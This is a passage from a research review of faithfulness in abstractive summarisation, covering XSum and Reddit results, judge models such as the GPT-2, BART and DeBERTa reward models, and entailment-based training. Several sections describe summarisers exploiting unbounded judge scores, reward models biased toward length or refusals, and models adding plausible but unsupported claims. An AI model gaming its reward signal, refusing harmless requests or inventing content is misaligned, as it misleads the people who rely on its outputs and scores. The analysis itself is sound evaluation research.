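Durmus and colleagues conclude that summaries which overlap less with their source are more likely to be unfaithful. The difference between the two datasets fits that conclusion, as every model the table lists for both was much less faithful on XSum. Within CNN/DM, though, the link disappears. BertSum reworded about three times as much as the pointer-generator but was far more faithful. Rewording is evidently much riskier for a weak model than for a better one.

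The comparison between datasets also mixes the effects of rewording and added information, because XSum's references are more heavily reworded and also contain a lot of information that isn't in the source. A model trained on them will learn to do both. Durmus and colleagues found that training data affected the amount of rewording more than the model's design did. When the pointer-generator was trained on CNN/DM, 7% of the three-word sequences in its full output, including copied sentences, were new, compared with 91% when it was trained on XSum.

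### A faithfulness curve

If copying makes summaries more faithful, a new training method can appear to improve faithfulness when it has only made the model copy more. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, devised a way to check for this. They used news headlines from a dataset called Gigaword and how-to articles from WikiHow, and avoided XSum because of its references. Their method has five steps:

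1. Measure the "coverage" of every reference summary in the training data, which is the percentage of its words that also appear in the source.
2. Sort the training examples by coverage and divide them into four groups of roughly equal size.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of BART on each group, without doing anything to encourage faithfulness. The copies trained on high-coverage references learn to copy more.
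4. Have each model summarise 200 articles, and ask three people per summary whether the article supports it.
5. Plot each model's faithfulness against the coverage of its summaries, and join the four points into a curve.

The curve shows how much faithfulness a developer can gain just by choosing training examples that copy more. Ladhak and colleagues compare any other system with the curve at the same coverage and call the difference its "effective faithfulness". On Gigaword, the model trained on the third group scored 86.7 for faithfulness, and the one trained on the fourth group, which copied most, scored 89.2. Both models are on the curve by definition, so the 2.5-point gain in faithfulness is not a gain in effective faithfulness. The fourth-group model is a better choice for somebody who only wants accurate text, but it is no better at rewording an article without making mistakes.

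The table applies this to the Gigaword results. The curve values assume straight lines between the four points.

| System | Coverage | Faithfulness | Curve at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, first group (copies least) | 50.3 | 71.8 | 71.8 | 0 |
| BART, second group | 60.6 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 0 |
| BART, third group | 73.6 | 86.7 | 86.7 | 0 |
| BART, fourth group (copies most) | 86.9 | 89.2 | 89.2 | 0 |
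| BART, all the training data | 76.1 | 83.3 | 87.1 | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6 | 87.2 | 87.8 | −0.6 |
| DAE | 78.2 | 86.3 | 87.5 | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6 | 84.2 | 81.7 | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation and DAE are earlier methods for improving faithfulness. Loss Truncation drops the training examples that the model predicts least well, and DAE trains only on the words of each reference summary that an automatic checker accepts. Both were more faithful than ordinary BART but also copied more from the source. Ladhak and colleagues infer that most of the improvement came from this extra copying.

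The Gigaword figures don't really support that inference. Moving along the curve from BART's coverage to Loss Truncation's would add less than a point of faithfulness, but Loss Truncation gained almost four. The figures do support the more modest conclusion that neither method did better than plain BART trained on a well-chosen quarter of the data. With 200 summaries per system, differences of a point or so could be due to chance.

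Ladhak and colleagues' own method, the selector, scores the summaries from the four BART models with a checker trained on the human judgements, then picks the most reworded one that passes. It copied less than ordinary BART and was slightly more faithful. To test what a perfect selector could do, they also used the human judgements themselves to choose summaries, which were 98% faithful at a coverage of 63.6. That result is too high because the same judgements both chose and scored the summaries, but it suggests that a faithful summary in fairly new words was usually available. The trade-off on these articles therefore came largely from the models rather than the task.

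### Forcing a model to copy more or less

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied copying without retraining anything. They changed how a trained model chooses its words, a stage called decoding. Normally the model looks for a summary that it considers probable. Dreyer and colleagues multiplied that probability by a penalty for each run of words copied from the article. For a run of ℓ words, the penalty is

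$$\lambda_h(\ell) = 2^{-\ell^2/h^2}$$

where h is the length at which the penalty equals one half. With h = 2, copying two words in a row halves a summary's score, and copying four in a row divides it by 16. Two separate two-word runs only divide it by four, so the penalty falls mainly on long passages that a reader would recognise. Dividing by λ instead of multiplying turns the penalty into a reward for copying.

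To measure the result, they defined a score called MINT:

$$\text{MINT}(x,y) = 1 - \text{hmean}(p_1, p_2, p_3, p_4, \text{lcsr})$$

Here p₁ to p₄ are the shares of the summary's single words and its two-, three- and four-word sequences that also appear in the article. lcsr is the length of the longest series of words that both texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, divided by the length of the summary. It detects copied sentences in which the model has swapped a few words. The harmonic mean (hmean) stays close to its smallest component, so a summary that reuses the article's vocabulary but none of its phrases still gets a high MINT score.

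The researchers applied this to BART models trained on three news datasets. For each of 17 settings, they asked people to judge whether one randomly chosen sentence from each of 600 summaries was consistent with the article. They call this consistency "factuality", and this report calls it faithfulness. Each cell below gives the MINT score followed by the percentage of sentences judged consistent.

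| Training data | Normal decoding | Strongest push to reword | Consistency at a MINT of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DM | 17.6, 91.2% | 70.8, 76.7% | 84.4% |
| Multi-News, first 800 words | 37.0, 73.5% | 76.2, 53.5% | 68.9% |
| Multi-News, first 500 words | 45.9, 66.5% | 79.7, 46.5% | 64.4% |
| XSum | 80.8, 45.3% | 88.3, 40.7% | 56.7% |

Every model's consistency fell as its wording moved away from the article. This is better evidence than a comparison between models, because only the decoding changed. How fast consistency fell depended on the training data. Across the full range of settings, each ten-point rise in MINT lowered consistency by about three percentage points for the CNN/DM model, about four for the XSum model, and about six for the Multi-News models.

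The last column is more useful for finding the causes because it compares models at the same distance from the source. There, the CNN/DM model was consistent 84% of the time and the XSum model 57%, a gap that new wording can't explain. Differences between the articles could also contribute, but the two Multi-News models come from the same collection, where each summary covers a cluster of articles. One was trained on the first 800 words of each cluster and the other on the first 500, with the same summaries. The 500-word model was less consistent, which Dreyer and colleagues attribute to training summaries that often mentioned things cut from the shorter input.

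People also judged whether the normal summaries or those from a mild push to reword were more informative and coherent. They preferred the reworded summaries on CNN/DM and the normal ones on XSum, with mixed results on Multi-News, so more rewording doesn't always mean higher quality. On CNN/DM, the summaries people preferred were slightly less consistent on average (87.0% against 91.2%), so higher quality didn't mean greater faithfulness there.

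### Inferences about people in conversations

Errors in news summaries mostly involve names, dates and events. Everyday conversations are closer than news to Reddit advice posts, because they involve families, partners and arrangements that nobody spells out. Ferracane and colleagues, who identified "circumstantial inference" in summaries of conversations, found that about 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained something inconsistent with the source. They contrast this with an earlier figure of under 5% for GPT-3's summaries of news.

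In one example, Peyton complains that Cameron hasn't brought a video game, and Cameron answers, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton "their daughter", which is a reasonable guess, though people also call their partners "honey".

The large language models must have made more such inferences than BART did. These inferences made up 38% of the large models' errors and 1% of BART's, and that gap can't be explained just by the large models making fewer errors of other kinds. BART would have needed 38 times as many errors in total to have made as many of these inferences. It didn't come close to that, since it was more consistent than Alpaca, one of the two large models.

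These errors are also harder to catch. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether a summary was consistent, its balanced accuracy was 73% on the older models' summaries and 60% on the large language models' summaries. Guessing would score 50% on either set. Using a separate prompt for each type of error, with worked examples, raised accuracy on the large language models' summaries to 70%. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a test of hallucination detection in several languages, likewise found that models are worse at detecting errors in summaries of dialogue than in answers to questions.

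### Why models add unsupported content

There are three plausible causes, and the evidence for them comes from different kinds of model.

The best-supported explanation for the early systems is that they imitated their reference summaries. XSum's references usually contain something that the article lacks, and models trained on them wrote summaries with the same fault at about the same rate. The Multi-News comparison also supports this explanation. Journalists add facts they know, but a model that has learned to add facts often has to invent them, which would explain why over 90% of the models' extrinsic additions were wrong. Reddit TL;DRs could teach the same habit, and later research found that faithfulness scores fell after fine-tuning on Reddit summaries.

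Imitation can't be the whole explanation, though. The XSum models produced intrinsic hallucinations more than twice as often as the journalists did, so they were also misrepresenting what the articles said. GPT-4 made its circumstantial inferences when it was prompted only for a summary, with no examples to copy, while BART had trained on example summaries and made hardly any.

Background knowledge better explains those inferences. In Maynez and colleagues' London example, a pretrained model added the year 2016, which was correct but not in the article. Of the four models they rated, the pretrained one also made the most true additions, although these were still a small minority. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) separates true additions from false ones in BART's summaries of XSum articles. Maynez and colleagues would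 allow true additions that improve a summary.

That rule is defensible for election dates, but it doesn't help much with Reddit posts. A model can use general knowledge to fill in "2016" correctly, but that knowledge will give it only a typical motive for a roommate.

A clear instruction may keep models from adding background knowledge. *Hunt Instead of Wait* (2026) tested models that analyse databases, using prompts that restricted them to patterns in the data. It counted true findings that the model couldn't have derived from the data it had looked at. The rate was zero for most models, 0.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and 4.1% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Data analysis leaves less room for guessing than a personal post does, so these rates are probably lower than those for summaries of such posts.

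The third possible cause is that people reward smooth, informative text, and training on their choices then reinforces it. This can't explain the early news results, because those models learned from reference summaries rather than human preferences, but it could matter a great deal for later models. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) had models answer in more and less assertive styles, then compared crowdworkers' error counts with experts'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them when the answer was assertive. "She wants to move out" is more assertive than "I don't know if she's planning to leave", so the same bias would favour summary C. However, the experiment wasn't specific to summaries.

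Two findings on news summaries support this explanation indirectly. Durmus and colleagues' raters agreed less about the faithfulness of XSum summaries than of CNN/DM ones, which suggests that errors are harder to see in reworded text. Dreyer and colleagues' raters preferred the less consistent summaries on CNN/DM. *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* (2024) warns that training on human preferences doesn't guarantee better faithfulness. Faithfulness can still improve with such training, as in OpenAI's 2020 experiments on Reddit posts, where accuracy rose along with quality.

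Invented motives seem most likely to come from the model's background knowledge, and human preferences seem a likely reason why training doesn't remove them. Nobody has yet separated these causes in a single experiment on Reddit posts.

### How often newer models add unsupported content

The best human measurements come from Ding and colleagues, whose annotators checked summaries sentence by sentence. They judged 3% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sentences unfaithful, 6% of GPT-5's and 32% of those from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. Another 16% of GPT-5's sentences were ambiguous or depended on outside knowledge, a larger share than for most of the other models, so a strict reader would object to over a fifth of its sentences.

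A rate per sentence also understates how many summaries contain an error. The summaries in this test averaged five sentences. If 6% of sentences are unfaithful and the errors are spread at random, about 27% of five-sentence summaries will contain at least one unfaithful sentence. If errors cluster in difficult summaries, the share will be lower.

Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting hallucinations, tests far more models but uses a judge model instead of people. Its original leaderboard used 1,000 fairly short documents. In August 2025, according to a copy on Ecosyste.ms, the best models on it had rates below 1%. Vectara then built a harder test with over 7,700 articles on subjects such as law, medicine and sport, some of them very long. The prompt includes the words "Do not infer", yet the rates were much higher:

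| Model | Summaries with unsupported content, by Vectara's judge |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% |
| GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 | over 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% |

The later figures available come second-hand from CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026), a vendor's blog post that draws on Vectara's leaderboard as of May 2026. It gives hallucination rates of 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Stronger models have come out since, but up to that point greater general ability had not led to lower rates on this test, and a small, cheap model did better than several of the strongest.

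All of these rates are low compared with the 73% to 79% that Maynez and colleagues found, but much of the difference comes from XSum, not from progress. In 2020, people gave BertSum, trained on CNN/DM, a faithfulness rating of 95%, which is close to GPT-5's result on other documents. Developers now usually prompt a general model instead of training one on references like XSum's, which alone removes a large source of errors.

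Copying is still linked to faithfulness. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) compared six language models on 839 questions about supplied texts and found that the models that copied more hallucinated less. The kinds of error have changed more, at least in summaries of conversations, where logical errors have become less common and plausible but unsupported inferences more common.

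This makes automatic rates harder to trust. Vectara's own researchers acknowledge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) that both specialised detectors and general language models still struggle to identify hallucinations. The best detector Ding and colleagues tested, GPT-5 with access to the web pages their annotators had used, found 72% of the unfaithful sentences, but a quarter of the sentences it flagged were faithful. Detectors based on language models also tended to treat sentences that depended on outside knowledge as supported by the document.

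## 2021 to 2024: one judge for quality, another for faithfulness

Training a summariser on both quality and faithfulness requires two scores for each of many thousands of summaries, most of which the model writes during training. People can't score that many, so researchers use judge models, and for Reddit posts they keep reusing the same few small public ones. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, paired a judge based on OpenAI's 2020 method, which they describe as focusing on completeness, with a judge for factuality. Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Rewards-in-Context*, name three judges, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* still used all three in 2026.

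| Judge | Training examples | Output | Accuracy on human comparisons of Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (quality) | Human choices between Reddit summaries | One score | Not reported, but about 60% for very similar models |
| DeBERTa (quality) | Human choices from several datasets, including the Reddit one | One score | 71% |
| BART (faithfulness) | News summaries, some with names or numbers swapped | A "Hallucinated" score and a "Faithful" score | Not reported |

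### The GPT-2 judge

The usual quality judge is *gpt2_reward_summarization*, which a developer named Tristan published on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. It gives each summary of a post a single score and was trained on the human comparisons that OpenAI collected. Its file size suggests about 125 million parameters, a tenth as many as the smaller of OpenAI's two reward models from 2020.

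The model has no documentation, and so no accuracy figure. The best substitute is the figure in Hugging Face's *Summarization Example*, a guide to training this kind of judge from GPT-2, which reports "slightly over 60% validation accuracy". This means that on about 60% of the pairs of summaries held back from training, the judge gave the higher score to the one people preferred. The same developer also published two documented near-copies, *gpt2_summarization_reward_model*, which scored 60.2%, and *gpt2-summarization_reward_model*, which scored 60.1%. A version built on the much larger GPT-2 XL, *gpt2 xl summarization reward model*, peaked at 62.2%.

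The GPT-2 judge's score is not very good. It is less than halfway between the 50% expected from guessing and the roughly 75% agreement between people in OpenAI's 2020 tests.

The size of its scores may be even less reliable than their order. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a judge that gives each summary in every pair a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The near-copy with 60.2% accuracy had a loss of 0.67 on the held-back pairs after its first pass through the training data and 0.74 after its fifth, although its loss on the training pairs kept falling. Assuming it used the standard loss, it ended up so overconfident that its probabilities were worse than a constant 50%. Reinforcement learning uses the size of a score, so a summariser can receive a large reward for a difference that means little.

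A noisy judge can still be useful for comparing two summarisers, because random errors mostly cancel out when researchers average over 2,000 posts, but biases remain. OpenAI's smaller reward model gave higher scores to summaries with an invented closing question, and its larger one scored long summaries too highly. The GPT-2 judge was trained on the same comparisons and has far fewer parameters, so it probably has similar biases, but nobody seems to have published tests for them.

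It also doesn't measure quality separately from faithfulness. OpenAI's labellers took accuracy into account when they chose the better summary, so a judge that predicted their choices well would mark down some unfaithful summaries.

### The BART judge

The faithfulness judge is *bart-faithful-summary-detector*, made by CogComp, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. It is a version of BART-base, the smaller of the two main BART models. Its input is the summary followed by the source, and it returns one score for "Hallucinated" and one for "Faithful".

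The example in its documentation uses a one-sentence article about Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General of the United Nations. The General Assembly re-elected him on 21 June 2011. The bad summary gives the year as 2007 and the good one as 2011. The code checks that the good summary gets the higher "Faithful" score, which it does.

Writing z_F and z_H for the "Faithful" and "Hallucinated" scores, the judge's probability that a summary is faithful is

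$$P(\text{faithful}) = \sigma(z_F - z_H)$$

*Which Preferences to Train On?* uses z_F alone as the reward instead of this probability, and z_F has no upper limit. Suppose one summary scores 3 for "Faithful" and −3 for "Hallucinated", and another scores 5 and −5. Their probabilities of being faithful are almost the same, at 99.8% and 99.995%, but the second gets two more points of reward. A summariser can therefore keep increasing its reward by making its summaries look more like what the judge treats as typical of faithful text, even when the probability is already close to 100%.

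### How the BART judge learned about faithfulness

The judge comes from work by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*. They wanted to repair summaries of the BBC articles in XSum, where most reference summaries contain something the article doesn't support. They made the training data as follows:

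1. Choose reference summaries in which every named entity also appears in the article. Entities here include people, places, dates and quantities. Label these summaries as faithful.
2. Run a program that finds the entities in the summary and the article and sorts them by type.
3. Make unfaithful versions of each summary by replacing its entities with others of the same type from the article.
4. Train BART to tell the original summaries from the altered ones.

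The negatives all came from swapping names, dates and quantities. For example, the full article about Ban also mentions 1 January 2012, the day his second term began. Putting that date in place of the election date would produce a fluent sentence with one wrong detail, which the judge could detect only by comparing details closely. Chen and colleagues report that models trained on MNLI, a standard entailment dataset, didn't detect such errors well enough.

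The training loss for an original summary with score ŷ⁺ and an altered one with score ŷ⁻ is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{XE}}(\hat{y}^+, 1) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{XE}}(\hat{y}^-, 0) + \max(0,\; \hat{y}^- - \hat{y}^+ + \gamma)$$

The first two terms are cross-entropy losses, which penalise wrong labels. The last term penalises the judge unless the original scores at least γ higher than the altered version.

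To repair a new summary, Chen and colleagues swapped its suspicious entities for others in the article and kept the version that scored highest. This changed 13% of the summaries from a BART model trained on XSum. Annotators checked 95 of the changed summaries, and the share they judged faithful rose from 24% to 60%. But the share with intrinsic hallucinations, which misuse material from the article, rose from 2% to 29%. In one case, the original summary correctly said Helmut Kohl died at 87, but the judge gave a higher score to a version that said he died at 39. The article evidently didn't give his age, so no correct replacement was available. The 39 was a misplaced number from the article, a kind of error the judge had been trained to avoid.

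### How many errors it finds

Chen and colleagues also tested the judge on the four sets of summaries that Maynez and colleagues had annotated by hand. Between 80% and 88% of the summaries it flagged contained hallucinations. But Maynez and colleagues had found hallucinations in 73% to 79% of all these summaries, so flagging them at random would have been right nearly as often.

The last column in the table gives the share of faithful summaries that the judge must have flagged by mistake. It follows from the other figures if both papers counted hallucinations the same way.

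| Writer of the summaries | Summaries with hallucinations | Flagged summaries that had them | Hallucinated summaries flagged | Faithful summaries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 75% | 80% | 58% | 45% |
| Convolutional network | 79% | 88% | 62% | 32% |
| Transformer | 79% | 82% | 57% | 49% |
| Pretrained Transformer | 73% | 81% | 38% | 25% |

The BART judge was only slightly better than chance at telling hallucinated summaries from faithful ones. Its balanced accuracy works out at between 54% and 65%, whereas a judge that flagged the same share of both would score 50%. It also missed more of the pretrained model's hallucinations than of any other model's. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because fewer of them involved entities or quantities, which were at fault in 57% of that model's hallucinated summaries and 80% of the ordinary Transformer's.

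These results are on news, the kind of text the judge trained on. There is no obvious reason to expect better results on first-person Reddit posts.

### Why it may miss an invented motive

Given summary B of the invented roommate post, the training procedure might change the landlord's deadline from Friday to Sunday, since both days appear in the post. It would never produce "because she wants to move out", since that clause contains no name, date or quantity. The judge's training negatives include invented motives, feelings or causes only if one happened to be in a sentence with a swapped name.

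The positive examples may be an even bigger problem. Chen and colleagues re-examined the 500 XSum references that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, and found unsupported entities in 36% and unsupported numbers in 18%. Removing all of these references would leave at least 46%, but only 23% of the 500 were faithful. If the training data were similar, about half of the references that passed the filter still contained something the article didn't support. The judge learned to label these faithful too, so it may have learned to accept additions as long as the names and numbers match.

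It can also be too strict about harmless inferences. One article described three fugitives without using "three" or "3". The summariser correctly wrote that three had been arrested, but the judge ranked "two" higher. Such a judge could mark down "the roommate I split the rent with" while passing the invented motive.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that detecting hallucinations often requires commonsense reasoning, and that looking only at entities and quantities is probably not enough. They built their tool to correct names and numbers in news summaries, so it seems unfair to blame them for its later use as a general measure of faithfulness.

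The judge may still be able to detect other errors, such as a motive that the post never mentions. BART had already been trained on a lot of other text, and spotting a wrong date requires comparing the summary with the source, a skill that could carry over to other errors. But nobody appears to have tested the judge against human judgements of Reddit summaries. Until somebody does, a high score is better evidence that the names and numbers are right than that the summary adds nothing to the post.

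### The DeBERTa judge

The second quality judge is *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023) from OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open chatbot. OpenAssistant trained it on four datasets: OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, comparisons of answers from WebGPT (an OpenAI model that searched the web to answer questions), Anthropic's comparisons of chatbot replies, and a set of synthetic replies.

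*Reward model trained from human feedback*, a copy of the DeBERTa judge's documentation, reports accuracies of 71.5% on the summaries, 61.6% on the WebGPT answers, 69.3% on Anthropic's data and 99.9% on the synthetic replies. The 71.5% is close to the rate at which OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other. If the test pairs were comparable, the DeBERTa judge is much better than the GPT-2 judge at predicting which summary people will prefer.

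But the judge predicts which text people will prefer, so its scores can reflect whatever people overlook. In the example in its documentation, someone just out of jail asks for suggestions about their future, and the judge scores a friendly reply above an insult. A high score doesn't show that a summary is faithful to its post.

Yang and colleagues describe their two preference judges as trained on different datasets, which is correct but a little misleading. Both were trained on OpenAI's summary comparisons, and the DeBERTa judge was also trained on three other datasets. If both prefer summaries that end in a question, that could be a single bias from the data they share.

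### Training and testing with the same judge

*Which Preferences to Train On?* uses the GPT-2 and BART judges both to train its summarisers and to evaluate them, which can hide a judge's mistakes. The paper's chatbot experiments did use other judges. There, the reward model for harmlessness favoured refusals even when the question was about the health benefits of yogurt, while a different harmlessness judge penalised the same refusals. The paper reports no such check for its Reddit summaries, so a summariser that had learned to exploit the BART judge would appear very faithful.

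One way around the problem is to have a strong language model compare the finished summaries. Many papers do this, but usually without prompting the model to consider faithfulness.

### The prompt for win rates

The prompt comes from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They gave GPT-4 two versions. In the simpler one, they asked which summary better covers the most important points of a forum post. In the other, they also ruled out unimportant or irrelevant details and asked for a "precise and concise" summary. GPT-4 compared the summaries in one sentence and then answered "A" or "B".

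The longer version reappears almost word for word in later papers, including *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) and *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025). Neither prompt mentions unsupported claims. The closest term is "precise", which GPT-4 could interpret as accurate or just specific.

The phrase "irrelevant details" doesn't cover invented motives either. Summary C's claim that the roommate wants to move out is highly relevant, since it answers the poster's question. A judge following the prompt literally could give C credit for a clear main point and mark down summary B for being vague about what is going on.

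A strong model might penalize the invented content without being told to. But this would depend on the model rather than the instructions, so a newer GPT could produce different win rates from the same summaries. The one-sentence comparison also leaves little room for checking claims one at a time.

Some researchers have changed the prompt, with different consequences for faithfulness:

- *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* counts any summary of more than 48 words as a loss. This discourages padding, and shorter summaries usually make fewer claims, but one invented motive easily fits into 48 words.
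- *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) includes a version in which the judge refers to the human-written summary while deciding. On Reddit, this could give a model credit for guessing "due to exams" in the 18-year-old's case.
- *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards* (2024) ends its prompt with a reminder that the better summary is the one that best aligns with the original text and human preference. This at least mentions the source, but it treats the two criteria as one, and gives no guidance for a case like the bride-to-be's, where they conflict.

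Adding a sentence about unsupported claims wouldn't fully fix the prompt, because GPT-4 would still have to combine everything into a single choice. Asking it two separate questions would be better.

### Newer checkers

Language models can now check faithfulness much more directly. A claim-by-claim checker splits a summary into statements and looks for support for each one in the source. In the opening sentence of summary C, it would check the motive separately from the shared rent. Unlike the BART judge, it doesn't need a name or a number to compare, but without a rule for inferences it might reject both claims.

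The best measured results are much better than the BART judge's. GPT-5, the strongest detector in Ding and colleagues' sentence-by-sentence test, missed just over a quarter of the unfaithful sentences, but its results imply that it wrongly flagged around 4% of the others. The BART judge wrongly flagged between 25% and 49% of faithful news summaries. The two tests used different texts, and one assessed single sentences while the other assessed whole summaries. A summary of several sentences is easier to flag wrongly than a single sentence, but XSum summaries are only one sentence long, so the gap is probably real.

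Plausible inferences are still hard to judge. They were common in the conversation summaries that Ferracane and colleagues studied, and ChatGPT's balanced accuracy on those summaries reached only 70%, even with the more detailed prompts.

How often a checker agrees with people also depends on how it combines its results. Zhang and colleagues found that people tend to forgive one bad sentence in a good summary, so a developer who chose the method with the highest agreement could get a checker that passes summaries with invented motives. It would be better to measure agreement on individual claims.

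None of these measurements was specific to Reddit posts, and no published test shows that the BART judge or a newer checker can reliably detect invented motives in summaries of them. An obvious first step would be to run the checkers on the Reddit summaries that OpenAI's labellers scored for accuracy in 2020, to see whether their scores match people's judgments about errors in general. Testing them on motives would require new annotations, because a single accuracy score doesn't show which claim a labeller objected to.

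## 2023 and 2024: training for faithfulness alone

The simplest way to train a summariser with a faithfulness judge is to leave quality out of the training signal. Several groups have tried this or something close to it, often on Reddit posts. The risk is that summaries become more faithful by containing less.

### Why a short copied sentence scores well

An entailment judge should give summary A of the invented roommate post a score close to 100%, because A is copied from the post and any text entails its own sentences. Summary B is also faithful, but would probably score a little lower because the judge can misread a paraphrase. Every extra claim adds another chance of a low score. If the judge is 95% sure of each of three independent claims, it should be about 86% sure of all three. A summariser trained only on this score therefore does best by copying one short sentence.

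Some judges favour copying even more. *Where did you get that?* (2025) found that SummaC, a checker that compares each summary sentence with each source sentence, consistently gave extractive summaries the highest scores. A reworded sentence often draws on several source sentences, so no single one entails it. In summary B, for example, the landlord's deadline and the unaffordable rent come from different sentences of the post.

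### An entailment model as the reward

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used such a judge as the reward. They first fine-tuned T5, a Google language model, on reference summaries. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, using a reward that amounts to

$$R(x,y) = (1-\alpha)\log p(x,y) - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

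where p is the judge's probability that post x entails summary y. The second term is the KL penalty, and α sets its strength. They tried values of 0.1 and 0.2.

The penalty was their main protection against short copied summaries, and the formula shows how it works. In theory, the best possible model under this reward is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\; p(x,y)^{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$$

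The exponent is 9 when α is 0.1 and 4 when α is 0.2. A summary that the judge gives a 50% chance of being faithful therefore becomes 512 times less likely, relative to one it gives a 100% chance, when α is 0.1, and 16 times less likely when α is 0.2. Two summaries with the same score keep their original odds. A copied sentence thus becomes more likely relative to unfaithful summaries but hardly at all relative to full, faithful ones, provided the starting model already writes those.

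The protection failed for the smallest model, which had 220 million parameters. Its summaries shrank to half the length of the references, while those from the versions with 770 million and 11 billion parameters became only slightly shorter. Roit and colleagues suggest that larger models can satisfy both parts of the reward at once, and that a larger starting model assigns a lower probability to uninformative summaries.

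On the Reddit data, they used the largest model with the weaker penalty. They compared it with the fine-tuned model it started from and with published summaries from OpenAI's larger 2020 model trained with human feedback.

| Model | Entailed, according to the judge | Q² score | Words also in the post | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 94.1% | 74.3 | 91.4% | 27.7 |
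| Entailment reward | 99.4% | 77.6 | 92.9% | 26.6 |
| OpenAI, human feedback | 94.6% | 74.2 | 89.2% | 37.1 |

The scores in the first column come from the same judge that supplied the reward, so they were bound to rise. Q² is a better test because it uses a different method, checking whether questions about the summary have the same answers in the summary and the source. Q² scores also rose, but by only three points. Summaries became about one token shorter and copied slightly more, and ROUGE scores barely changed. These results don't suggest that quality collapsed, but nobody rated these Reddit summaries.

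People did rate 100 of the news summaries from XSum, with three raters for each. The figures are the percentages of positive answers.

| Model | Faithful | Captures the main idea | Concise | Comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27% | 62% | 35% | 99% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.2 | 39% | 71% | 45% | 98% |
| Entailment reward, α = 0.1 | 57% | 78% | 61% | 99% |

Training for faithfulness alone also improved these summaries in other ways, and the weaker penalty gave the better results. XSum probably explains much of this, because models trained on it add many unsupported details, and removing them makes a summary both more concise and more faithful. Roit and colleagues looked at 60 summaries for which the judge's verdict changed during training, and 27 of them had lost a detail, such as the offence for which two people were arrested. The raters weren't asked whether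 a useful detail was missing. Leaving "by Friday" out of a summary of the roommate post would make it more concise but much less helpful.

The judge passed about 95% of the news summaries from the α = 0.1 model, but people found only 57% faithful. Of the 39 summaries that most raters rejected, 28 had small additions such as names, numbers or job titles. One correctly called a man the Irish ambassador, although the article never mentioned his job. The judge had accepted most of these additions, possibly because it relied on background knowledge. It could also accept a typical motive that the summariser added for a roommate, since it might rate that motive as plausible too.

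### Careful decoding against random sampling

*Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback* describes MPO, a training method that doesn't use a judge. A fine-tuned summariser summarises each post twice. The first summary comes from beam search, which keeps the most probable partial summaries at each step and extends them. The second comes from random sampling, which sometimes picks improbable words. DPO then trains the model to prefer the first.

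Beam search should favour text that the post supports, because words that are probable given a post tend to be related to it. In the training pairs from GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, the beam-search summaries averaged 89 on AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well a source supports a summary, and the random ones averaged 25.

But an invented motive can also be highly probable. If beam search produces "she wants to move out", MPO will reinforce it. The random GPT-J summaries were also close to gibberish, because the researchers set the sampling temperature so high that unlikely words were almost as common as likely ones. A model can tell those summaries from sensible ones without noticing an unsupported claim. When the researchers replaced them with more sensible summaries, made by taking the most probable word at each step, training went badly wrong and AlignScore fell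 to 52.

The table gives the main results for GPT-J on Reddit posts, all decoded with beam search. FactCC is another automatic measure of faithfulness.

| Training | AlignScore | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 89.2 | 64.2 | 26.7 |
| Reinforcement learning on human preferences | 83.1 | 54.4 | 23.6 |
| DPO on human preferences | 88.1 | 61.7 | 27.2 |
| MPO | 91.6 | 72.1 | 26.1 |

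MPO also raised AlignScore from 87.9 to 92.1 for Mistral-7B, but only from 84.9 to 85.3 for LLaMA2-7B. In one example, a woman writes that she doesn't know what a male friend wants from her. The DPO model's summary adds "and I don't know what I want from the boy", a doubt that doesn't appear in the paper's abridged version of her post. The MPO summary leaves this out, describing what happened and asking what he wants.

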